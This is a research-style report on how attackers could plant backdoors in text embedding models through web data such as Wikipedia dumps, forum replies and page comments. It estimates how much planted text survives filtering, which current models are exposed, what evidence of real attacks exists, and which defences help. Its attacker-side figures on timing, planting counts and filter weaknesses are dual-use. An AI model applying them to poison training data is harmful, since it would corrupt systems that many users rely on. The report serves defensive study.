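In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped making its mid-month dump, so an attacker has half as many chances a year. It also began publishing files from a new system that it considers more stable, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where its engineers track their work. The new files replace two of the old ones, the full edit history and the current version of every page. The old system still produces a third file, "pages-articles", which is a natural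 choice for training data because it contains article text without most discussion pages. When a user asked about this file, an engineer replied that there was no plan to remove it.

The old system probably still processes articles in a predictable order. In September 2025, a user reported a faulty dump, and the logs in OloffTheMeta (2025), *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, show that the files still covered consecutive ranges of page numbers. Wikimedia had moved the dump jobs to a new scheduler two months earlier, and some had failed and restarted. Such interruptions could unintentionally make the copying times harder to predict.

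For the new system, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a central table with the current version of every page, which Wikimedia updates once a day. The export runs from tables like this one on the 1st of the month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. If each export reads the table as it stood at a single moment, all articles have the same cut-off. An attacker would then not need to work out a separate time for each article, which could make frontrunning simpler. It is unclear at what hour the export fixes the text, and Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% doesn't apply to the new system.

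The new files also come with checksums, which let a user confirm that a download matches the file Wikimedia published. A checksum can't reveal a bad edit that was in place at the cut-off, because the edit would be part of the published file. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users to the new files instead of the old XML dumps, but developers will probably use both for some time, and many will train on copies of Wikipedia that someone else prepared from older dumps.

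### Forum archives

Carlini and colleagues measured copying times only for Wikipedia, but other sources of text pairs also publish copies. Two recent Stack Exchange releases are dated June 30 and December 31, 2025, so an attacker could guess roughly when the next one is due. Precise timing would probably help less there than on Wikipedia, because E5's rules require each answer to have an upvote, and an answer that moderators delete within the hour has little time to get one. An attacker would do better with an answer that stays up, and could post it months ahead.

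Reddit archives don't have to collect comments on a fixed date. If an archive collects comments soon after people post them, an attacker doesn't need to time the posts, because each comment has to last only until the archive collects it. The effect of E5's score rule then depends on when the archive records the votes. If it saves a new comment's starting score and never updates it, the comment will pass the rule even if readers later vote it far below zero.

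## How much planted text survives collection and filtering?

Planted text that reaches an archive in time may still never reach a model, because the developer's software has to extract it from its page, make it part of a pair and keep it through several rounds of cleaning. For comments on ordinary web pages, the best available estimate is that an attacker would have to try about 750 pages to get one comment into a language model's training data. For forum replies, the main obstacle is the consistency filter. It should remove nearly all mismatched pairs, but there is no obvious reason it would remove true pairs with a trigger added. The low estimates of how many pairs an attacker needs all come from mismatched pairs, the kind this filter should remove.

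### From a comment section to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a language model's training data. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl for comment sections. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words each. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

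| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the whole calculation is

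$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

If each attempt to plant a page has a chance *p* of reaching the training set, an attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts to get *n* pages in. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor their language models, and planting that many would take about 190,000 attempts.

This figure overstates the work involved because it counts every page the attacker looks at, including the 96.6% without comments. The attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments. But the 3.4% of pages with comments includes some that don't accept new ones from strangers. In a separate breakdown, whose page totals don't match the main sample, about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to look through roughly 820,000 pages to find enough. Spam filters and moderators would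 raise the number further, but the study didn't measure their effect.

Most of the losses seem to depend on the page rather than the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, probably because two pages with the same comment still differ in everything else. The English filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, a loss that a multilingual dataset might largely avoid.

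Advertisements did not give attackers a way to plant text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots for automatically placed ads on 330,567 pages and found no text ads. About 93% of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves a page without running the scripts that load the ads. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most ads loaded, but usually in a separate frame that keeps their content out of the page's text. About 6% of the slots added text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser.

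### What changes when the software wants pairs

The 0.13% figure doesn't apply to embedding models because their developers collect text pairs rather than whole pages. In E5's Common Crawl pairs, the page title serves as the query. Commenters can't write page titles, so a comment could carry a trigger only in the passage, unless the software also paired passages with each other.

E5's limit of 128 tokens per text also gives some accidental protection, because a passage that starts at the top of an article will usually end before the comments. Newer models accept longer texts. In *Nomic Embed* (2024), Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues pretrained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and *Multi-Task Contrastive Learning for 8192-Token Bilingual Text Embeddings* (2024) describes pairs made from page titles and page contents. A comment could fall within those limits, but 38 words in a 1,500-word passage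 would probably change its vector very little.

A Reddit comment is already the second half of a text pair, and it can't be discarded because a surrounding page fails a quality check. E5's developers filtered Reddit comments by score and length, then applied the consistency filter. Whether a planted forum reply survives depends almost entirely on the consistency filter.

### The top-two test

To build the filter, Wang and colleagues first trained a model on all 1.3 billion noisy pairs. For each pair, this model ranked the passage against a million random passages by similarity to the query. They kept the pair only if its passage ranked first or second, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples. About 21% of the pairs passed.

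The filter improved the average score on six retrieval tests. With 1 million training pairs, the score rose from 34.9 to 40.7. With the full dataset, it rose from 50.0 to 51.6, even though the unfiltered version had more than four times as many pairs.

Cleaning a dataset with a model trained on the same dirty data relies on neural networks' tendency to fit clean examples first and memorise noisy ones later. Millions of true pairs share general patterns, for example that questions about Python go with answers about Python. An accidental mismatch fits no such pattern, so the network has to memorise it separately. If training stops early enough, the model should therefore rank true pairs high and mismatches low.

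The following analysis of planted pairs is reasoning from how the filter works, not a measured result.

| Planted pair | If the filtering model hasn't learned the backdoor | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched, with a trigger in the query and a chosen kind of text as the passage | Almost always removed | Depends on how common that kind of text is |
| Mismatched, with the trigger in both texts | Usually removed | Probably kept |
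| True pair with a trigger added | Kept about as often as a similar clean pair | Kept at least as often |

If a query and its passage are unrelated, the passage is equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of about a million, so its chance of reaching the top two is about 2 in a million. On average, the filter would keep about 0.05 pairs out of 27,000, the largest number considered earlier for E5. Any real connection between the texts raises the odds.

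Even if the filtering model has learned the backdoor, it may still reject many of the planted pairs. Suppose the backdoor pulls triggered queries towards film reviews, and one web passage in 1,000 is a film review. The random pool then contains about 1,000 reviews, all close to the triggered query. Unless the model has also memorised the individual pair, the planted review is one of roughly 1,000 candidates for two places, so its chance of passing is about 0.2%. A filter that kept every pair above a fixed similarity could keep all the planted pairs.

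A true pair, such as a question about Python with a correct answer beneath it, should rank high even if it contains an unusual word. At E5's average survival rate of 21%, an attacker who wanted 3,000 such pairs in the training data would have to plant about 14,000. Good question-and-answer pairs would probably survive more often than average, since much of the raw collection was junk. If every planted pair survived, filtering would raise their share of the data almost fivefold. But no experiment has shown that 3,000 true pairs would be enough to create a backdoor.

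### Do models learn the clean pairs first?

The filter protects against mismatched pairs only if the filtering model hasn't learned them yet. Two studies of image-caption models tested something similar. In one of them, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found that early in training, the similarity between image and caption rises faster for clean pairs than for poisoned ones. To test whether this gap was wide enough to use as a filter, they trained a CLIP model on 1 million pairs, some of them poisoned, stopped at the first pass, when the gap was largest, and discarded every pair below a similarity threshold. Because they knew which pairs were poisoned, they could set the threshold to catch a chosen share of them, which a real developer couldn't do.

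| Poisoned share of the data | Clean pairs lost when removing 75% of the poison | Clean pairs lost when removing 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

E5's filter throws away 79% of all pairs. If the figures in the table applied to E5, it would catch more than 95% of the poison at the lowest rate but less than 75% at the two highest. Catching most of the poison may not be enough to stop an attack. When Yang and colleagues removed 75% or 85% of the poison at the lowest rate and trained new models, the attacks on single pictures still worked more than half the time, compared with 94% without a filter.

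In a second study, *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that when 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, one ordinary pass through the data was enough to make the poisoned pairs look like clean ones. To avoid this, they first trained the image and text networks separately, without matching images to their captions. They then made one pass over the pairs at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate and selected the most similar pairs as a "safe" set. Only 0.09% of the poisoned pairs got into that set, compared with 6.8% after two such passes.

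A single extra pass, even a very slow one, therefore let through about 75 times as much poison. The length of training could matter just as much for E5's filtering model, but Nussbaum and colleagues note that E5's developers didn't release details of the model or its training.

Research on image classifiers is less reassuring. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), loss fell faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, although the original BadNets attack was sometimes slower. Its explanation is that poisoned examples all push the classifier towards the same class, so their updates add up, while clean examples push it in many directions. Planted text pairs that share a trigger and a target would also push the model in a common direction.

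In both classifier studies, however, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster when they made up a larger share of the data. A few thousand planted pairs among 1.3 billion is a tiny share, so the filtering model should learn the trigger more slowly. But the experiments on dataset size suggest that the number of planted pairs matters more than their share. If so, a single pass might include enough of them for the model to learn the trigger. It's unclear from this evidence which effect would be stronger in E5.

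*Better Safe than Sorry* also tests true pairs, in which images carry a trigger but keep their correct captions. After the slow warm-up, the filter kept 5.5% of these pairs in the safe set, compared with about 11% of all pairs in a collection of that size, so the trigger roughly halved a pair's chance of being kept. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger making an image look less like its category. One odd word in a paragraph may have a smaller effect. Even if it also halved survival, an attacker could compensate by planting twice as many pairs.

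### Borrowing another embedder as the filter

Many developers now filter with an already trained embedding model instead of training one on the noisy data. Nussbaum and colleagues used gte-base, an embedder with 109 million parameters, and kept a pair only if its passage ranked in the top two among a million passages. This cut 470 million pairs to about 235 million. *MOSAIC* (2025) describes a similar filter built on gte-base. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes one that uses a small multilingual version of E5 and leaves 1.6 billion pairs in many languages.

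A borrowed model can't have learned from pairs planted after it was trained, so a top-two test using it should remove almost all the complete mismatches among them. This advantage disappears if the borrowed model and the new dataset both drew on the same old forum archive, because the model may then have learned from the same pairs it is supposed to filter out.

Borrowing an existing model as a filter could also pass a backdoor from one embedder to the next. A small E5 model screened the data for a newer embedder, which could in turn screen the data for another. A backdoored filter might keep poisoned pairs that a clean one would reject. No such case appears in these studies, and the top-two rule would limit the effect for the reasons given above. Still, a developer who uses a filter trained on web pairs also relies on whoever cleaned the filter's training data.

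The choice of filter also affects which honest pairs survive. Nussbaum and colleagues first considered a much smaller model, with 22 million parameters, but it regularly discarded correct pairs whose texts had few words in common. They also tried a fixed similarity threshold but abandoned it because it discarded good pairs and lowered retrieval scores. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty. A single model's loss at any one moment can't reliably separate noisy pairs from correct pairs that are hard. Making the filter stricter to catch more poison would therefore also remove these hard pairs, which may be the most useful ones for training.

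### Quality scores and duplicates

Before the consistency filter, developers usually apply checks that need less computation. The bilingual embedder's developers dropped very short, very long and repetitive texts and removed near-duplicates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work against text that people are already serving to AI crawlers. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 68% of the documents contained at least one error. The table shows how much of Poison Fountain's text passed their reconstructions of three public pipelines for language-model data.

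| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The random pages did worse partly because most weren't in English, so the comparison with real documentation is more informative. Much of Poison Fountain's output looks like technical documentation, and most of the text that the filters removed failed a rule about how many words contain letters. That rule removed genuine documentation even more often. None of the pipelines removed the text for being wrong. DCLM's learned quality classifier did no better, rating 43% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11% of real English web pages.

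Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples from published attacks, each alongside its clean original. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived slightly more often. One set consisted of film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, much like the "zx" captions in the image experiments. The trigger made no difference to survival in any of the three text pipelines. It lowered survival by 3.4 points when the researchers added a perplexity filter, which those pipelines don't have. E5's developers used a perplexity filter on web pages, but they describe no such step for Reddit.

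These simulations seem fairly realistic. The reconstructed FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the pages that Common Crawl had saved from a site full of machine-generated nonsense. Two of the crawls behind the released FineWeb dataset contained 36 such pages, so about one should have survived, and a search of the dataset found one.

Removing duplicates works only against copied text. One site among the tools that Zhang and colleagues traced reused a small set of pages under many addresses, so its 179 saved pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and all 14 of its saved pages were different. An attacker targeting an embedder would have a reason to vary the text even without deduplication, since the model probably learns the trigger less well from copies. If the software looks only for repeated text pairs, it also treats the same reply under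 100 different questions as 100 separate pairs.

### Rewriting the data

Some language model developers have another model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. To test what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned documents from four attacks, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. They used between 257 and 310 documents for each attack.

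| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger string | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, so the rewriting removed the trigger string but usually kept the content around it. Other trigger strings survived no more often than the one in the table.

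Rewriting would weaken an embedder backdoor that uses a rare string as its trigger. If only 6.7% of triggers survived, an attacker would need about 15 times as many planted pairs. Rewriting would probably also correct most of the grammar mistakes that Long and colleagues used as a trigger, since the instructions were to write high-quality English. It would be less effective against poisoning that ties one particular query to one particular text, which doesn't need an unusual string. It also wouldn't repair a mismatched pair, because paraphrasing a passage about Iron Age forts doesn't change its subject.

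Rewriting and consistency filtering therefore have different weaknesses. A dataset that went through both would mainly be vulnerable to true pairs that use an ordinary word as the trigger, and this attack was fairly weak in code search.

### Measuring survival in a private copy

A dataset's curators could measure much of this instead of inferring it. They could add harmless marked pairs to a private copy of their raw data, run the usual pipeline and count how many remain after each step. Each marked pair should be matched with an otherwise identical pair that lacks the trigger, so that the curators can tell whether a filter removes pairs because of the trigger or because of the type of text.

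The test should include loosely related pairs as well as perfect matches and complete mismatches. In code search, Li and colleagues found that disrupting the meaning slightly made a backdoor much stronger, and a top-two filter might still keep some such pairs. Curators who train their own filtering model should save copies of it at several points during training and compare which pairs each copy keeps. If the later copies keep far more of the marked mismatches than the earlier ones, the model is learning the poison and curators should stop training it sooner.

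## Which current embedding models are exposed, and has such poisoning been seen?

Embedding models from 2023 and 2024 learned largely from text pairs that outsiders could write, and their developers mostly named the sources. Since then, some developers have switched to pairs that a language model writes from web documents. Others still collect pairs from web pages but give fewer details. Investigators have found propaganda in a web archive that many developers use, but the two searches for real attacks described below didn't examine embedding models.

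How an outsider could affect a model depends on where its training text came from. Anyone who publishes a web page today might influence a fresh crawl. A frozen archive adds no new text but keeps anything planted before it closed. If a language model writes the queries for web documents, an outsider can write only the documents. Many new embedders start from a large language model (the backbone) already trained on web text, so they could inherit a problem from that text.

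### Models built on old archives

Other developers soon built models similar to E5. *Towards General Text Embeddings with Multi-stage Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GTE, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BGE, whose models had more than 20 million downloads in about eight months. Nussbaum and colleagues introduced Nomic Embed in 2024, and *Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Snowflake's Arctic Embed.

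| Model | Pairs used in pretraining | Main sources | Check that the two texts belong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 788 million | Reddit 41.5%, web pages 18.7%, hyperlinks and citations 13.4% | None |
| BGE | 100 million Chinese, 200 million English | For Chinese: web articles, the question site Zhihu, online encyclopedias, news | Similarity above a fixed threshold |
| Nomic Embed | 235 million | Reddit 28%, machine-written questions about Wikipedia 23%, Amazon reviews 16% | Top-two test, using GTE |
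| Arctic Embed | 308 million | Web search documents 71% | Similarity above a low threshold |

GTE had the weakest protection against mismatched pairs. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates from some datasets and applied simple length and vote rules to question-and-answer sites, but otherwise left the data unfiltered. E5's filter would almost certainly have removed a reply about Iron Age forts to a question about Python, but such a pair could have entered GTE's training data. GTE still beat E5 on retrieval tests after pretraining, so ordinary quality tests gave its developers little reason to add a filter.

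Most of GTE's training data came from collections others had already prepared, including a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and two copies of Reddit data. An attacker would have had to plant pairs years earlier, probably without knowing that anyone would use them to train GTE.

Nomic Embed shares some of GTE's exposure. Nussbaum and colleagues used GTE to filter their pairs, and both models' training data included Reddit pairs from the same public collection. That collection matches a post's title with its body, so one person writes both texts in a pair. If someone had poisoned it, GTE could have learned the backdoor and then helped the poisoned pairs pass Nomic's filter. There is no sign that this happened, and GTE may not have learned a rare trigger from a single pass through its data.

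BGE's developers scored the similarity of each Chinese pair with an existing model and kept pairs above 0.43. Loosely related pairs, which made a stronger backdoor in code search, are more likely to pass a fixed threshold than a top-two test. Arctic Embed's even looser check averaged each text's word vectors, which takes little computation, and required a similarity of only 0.3. Merrick and colleagues meant it to catch obvious failures, such as pages containing only an error message about JavaScript.

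Four of the five Arctic models also started from earlier models that had been pretrained on web pairs but not yet fine-tuned, three from E5 and one from Nomic Embed. A backdoor from E5's Reddit pairs could therefore have reached Arctic Embed even if Snowflake's own data were clean, though a second round of pretraining might have weakened it.

GTE, Nomic Embed and Arctic Embed were each trained for about one pass through their pairs, compared with 2.4 for E5. The earlier estimate for E5 was 410 to 3,700 planted pairs, based on how often training uses each one. The same rough method gives about 1,000 to 9,000 for a single pass.

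GTE's developers also sampled each source in proportion to the square root of its size, so training used pairs from small sources more often on average. If each category of source counted as a single dataset, training would have used a question-and-answer pair about three times on average and a Reddit pair less than once. A pair planted on a question-and-answer site would then have had about five times as much influence as one planted on Reddit. But GTE drew on 33 separate datasets, so the true ratio would vary.

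Outsiders can check the training data for some of these models. Nussbaum and colleagues released all of Nomic Embed's training pairs, and BGE's developers also published theirs. Arctic Embed used some public datasets, but its paper describes the largest part of the data only as web search data, and the dataset description doesn't name a search engine or collection date.

### Pairs written by language models

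At first, developers used text from language models mainly for fine-tuning. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) describes pretraining on about 1 billion pairs, mostly from the web, including 160 million from Reddit. The developers used only 500,000 examples written by OpenAI's models, to fine-tune one version.

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced all forum and paper pairs with about 150 million pairs written by Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) still used web pairs to train a small Google model. Two smaller projects, *Bekko Embedding* (2026) and *Neurograf v1* (2026), generate pairs in different ways.

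| Model | What language models wrote | What came from the web | Where an outsider's text could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | About 150 million pairs, including queries for existing documents | Documents from the data used to pretrain Qwen3 | The document in a generated pair, or the backbone's training text |
| EmbeddingGemma | Some of the fine-tuning data | Billions of page titles and body texts | Both texts of a pair, or the backbone's training text |
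| Bekko Embedding | Queries for existing documents | FineWeb-Edu, news, Wikipedia, and abstracts from arXiv and PubMed | The document in a generated pair |
| Neurograf (Romanian) | Most of about 1.2 million pairs, starting from a list of topics | No source documents for most pairs | Mainly the backbone's training text |

To make a retrieval pair for Qwen3 Embedding, the developers took a document from Qwen3's pretraining data. A retrieval model selected five kinds of reader who might look for it. Qwen3-32B then picked one and wrote a query that reader might type, following instructions about the query's type, length, difficulty and language.

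This process makes mismatched pairs hard to plant, because the language model writes each query to fit the document. An outsider would have to rely on true pairs, which were much less effective in the code-search experiments. A trigger would enter the query only if the language model copied it from the document. The model would probably leave out a meaningless string like "zx", but it might copy an unusual product name if the document is about that product. It may be easier to tie one particular query to one text, since the model is likely to write that query if the text clearly answers it.

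Bekko Embedding's developers use a small model to generate seven types of query in bulk, including keywords and titles. These short queries seem more likely than full questions to repeat an odd word from the document, but this would need testing.

A planted page would first have to get into the backbone's pretraining data, so the estimate that about one attempt in 750 gets a comment into a language model's training data is more relevant to Qwen3 Embedding than to E5. An attacker with their own website might do better. The developer would also have to choose the planted page when generating pairs.

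Generated pairs could make a backdoor harder to remove. E5's fine-tuning used only labelled data, but Zhang and colleagues reused about 12 million generated pairs at that stage, selecting those with a similarity above 0.7. If a poisoned pair passed this check, it could reinforce the backdoor during fine-tuning.

Qwen3 Embedding's loss function may give some accidental protection against poisoning. It leaves out any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the query's own passage, because such a text may be a good answer. If a planted passage is badly mismatched with its query, many negatives could be left out, so training would push the query and passage together less strongly. Negatives that score less than 0.1 above the planted passage would remain, so the rule wouldn't stop every mismatch.

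Outsiders have the least control over the pairs when developers generate both texts from a list of topics, as Neurograf's developers mostly did. But *Neurograf v1* notes that the two texts in many of these pairs share much of their wording, which makes the training task easier than real retrieval. Web documents provide more varied text, so developers have a reason to keep using them despite the risk.

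### Fresh crawls and language-model backbones

EmbeddingGemma is the clearest example here of a recent model that still uses web-mined pairs on a very large scale. Schechter Vera and colleagues describe "billions of title and body text pairs crawled from websites", alongside data for question answering, sentence similarity and code search. Their account of this training stage doesn't name the websites or say when they were crawled, so readers can't tell whether a page published today could affect a later version, or how well the developers filtered out mismatched pairs.

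EmbeddingGemma also learns to match the vectors of a larger embedder, Gemini Embedding. If Gemini Embedding is clean, this should counteract a planted pair, because it would place a query containing the trigger according to the query's ordinary meaning. If Gemini Embedding had a backdoor, EmbeddingGemma could learn it too, as long as the trigger appeared in the training text.

Like many newer embedders, EmbeddingGemma started from a language model, Gemma 3. In the developers' tests, the design averaged 60.4 on a multilingual benchmark when starting from a version of Gemma 3 and 45.2 when starting from random weights. Much of the embedder's ability therefore comes from text used earlier to train its backbone. Of the roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in EmbeddingGemma's training, 334 billion belonged to the two embedding stages. The rest were used to adapt Gemma 3 on its original pretraining data.

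It's unclear whether a backdoor in a language model would become a useful backdoor in an embedder. The 250-document attack made language models write gibberish after a trigger, but embedders don't generate text. An embedder might still process triggered text in an unusual way, and if the trigger were rare, contrastive training would include few examples that could correct this. But an attacker would benefit only if the trigger also moved queries towards a chosen kind of text. Replacing web pairs with generated ones wouldn't remove any backdoor inherited from the language model.

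### What recent releases disclose

Developers still use web-mined pairs. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026), a November comparison of model designs, describes pretraining on large sets of weakly supervised pairs and then fine-tuning as the standard method. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists GitHub code paired with descriptions, another source outsiders can contribute to.

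NVIDIA released one of the newest families of embedding models on December 1, 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes the training data and reports that the family leads the retrieval leaderboard RTEB. A description can help readers judge which sources outsiders could write to, but they would need the text pairs themselves to search for a trigger.

The NVIDIA release also shows how a backdoor could outlast the model in which it began. Nemotron 3.5 Embed adds support for document images but keeps the text vectors of Nemotron 3 Embed, so that customers can continue using their existing indexes. The newer model would probably inherit any backdoor in those vectors, though nothing suggests there is one.

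*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) announced Google's open model for text and other media on October 6, 2026. The 2025 paper's account of the earlier model's training data doesn't show what this successor was trained on, so we can't assume that both models have the same exposure.

Developers often disclose less about the training data of models that handle images as well as text. Xie (2026), in *OpenEmbed*, notes that companies offer the leading ones without releasing all the data used to turn a backbone into an embedder. Google, Amazon and ByteDance offer theirs only through paid services, while Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA release the weights. The OpenEmbed release includes 51 million training pairs from 122 datasets, along with the code and weights. But the model is built on Qwen3.5, so auditing those pairs would not cover the backbone's earlier training.

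Nussbaum and colleagues made a similar complaint about text embedders in 2024, when OpenAI and Voyage had released few details about how they trained their commercial models. Outsiders can't judge whether such a model is exposed without knowing whether the developer used web pairs, when it collected them and how it filtered them. If a company publishes only the weights, researchers can test the model, but they would have to guess the trigger or find another sign of the backdoor.

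### Searching for hijacked domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains. They searched for domains that had both changed owner and started serving different images since the dataset's release. A new owner alone is weak evidence of poisoning, and websites often change their images for harmless reasons.

A check of domains that hosted more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M found one match, a domain that a squatter had bought and that returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact file comparison found two more possible cases, but neither domain had changed owners. Their domain records had briefly lapsed, and the sites had saved the same images in a different format.

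For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original image vectors with those from two later downloads. By August 2022, nine months after the original version, about 183 million images (roughly 45% of the dataset) had changed. The changes affected 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains, but none of them showed the pattern of an attack. The researchers also looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

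This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, obvious domain-purchase attack on these two datasets. The search would have missed an attacker who owned a website from the beginning, and the check of Conceptual Captions excluded domains with ten or fewer images. The results are also weak evidence about text pairs, which developers usually get as stored text.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

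There is stronger evidence that propagandists' text reaches the archives used for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* reports an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The researchers looked for articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk with the help of AI. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

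The site's instructions to crawlers linked to a list of its pages, which made the articles easy to find. Websites from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, had less success because they loaded their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive stored those pages without the article text.

DFRLab couldn't properly test whether a language model had learned from Pravda, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, end in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023, but the model could also have learned the text from another copy.

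Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian influence operation, but the model didn't reproduce any of that site's articles in the same test. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab concludes that language-model training data is already compromised. The RT result supports this if "compromised" means that the data contained propaganda, but it doesn't show how much the propaganda changed the model's answers.

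The Pravda pages don't amount to a backdoor in an embedder. Mass propaganda is meant to influence answers to ordinary questions, so it needs no trigger and works best when many people encounter it. The audit doesn't describe any trigger, and ordinary articles under suitable headlines would give an embedder correctly matched pairs. Those pairs might teach it to associate certain names with certain claims, but so would other news about the same subjects.

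If software made one title-and-passage pair from each of the 40,000 Pravda pages, there would be more pairs than the largest number of planted pairs considered for E5, although filters would remove some. The audit still suggests that a well-funded group can get enough text into Common Crawl, and that using that text to create a backdoor may be harder.

### How much the lack of confirmed cases shows

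Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They studied image datasets, and DFRLab tested a language model, so neither investigation can rule out a backdoor in an embedding model. Some people do try to damage training data. Poison Fountain is one such effort, but it is untargeted and has no known connection to an embedding model.

The lack of a confirmed case is probably only weak evidence that popular embedders are free of backdoors planted through web text. Few people have looked, most recent training data is closed, and the grammar-error backdoor barely changed a retriever's scores on ordinary queries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that at least one popular embedder contains such a backdoor. If investigators had a 90% chance of finding and reporting it, the lack of a confirmed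 case would reduce that estimate to about 1%. If they had only a 5% chance, which seems closer to the present situation, the estimate would fall to about 9.5%.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Someone who wants a page to rank well can plant a document in a search corpus and quickly see the result. Poisoning an embedder's pretraining could take years, and the attacker wouldn't know whether a developer had collected the text or whether anyone would use the finished model.

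## What would prevent or detect such poisoning?

A developer can try to stop a planted pair when copying text from the web, when turning it into pairs, during training or before releasing the model. The defences applied earliest need few resources and are fairly well understood, but they stop only text that changes after a dataset lists it or that moderators soon remove. They miss a planted forum reply that looks helpful and stays up for years, and most methods for catching it later come from research on images or language models.

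### Hashes and delayed snapshots

To prevent split-view poisoning, a dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash beside each web address. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes at all. The developer's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match the published one. Someone who buys the domain later can't make a different file with the same hash.

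Carlini and colleagues suggested that the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied include hashes, and six now do: Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor, LAION-400M and three other LAION collections. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had them, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The researchers therefore added an optional check to img2dataset, which made 75% of the requests to their domains.

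The main drawback of checking hashes is that it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those that have been resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images that Conceptual Captions listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

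Hashing a whole web page would work badly because the hash would change whenever the site updated a date or an advertisement. Hashing only the extracted title and passage would avoid this, as long as everyone used the same extraction software. But most text-pair datasets contain the text itself, so a hash, like the checksums on Wikimedia's files, would confirm only that a copy arrived intact.

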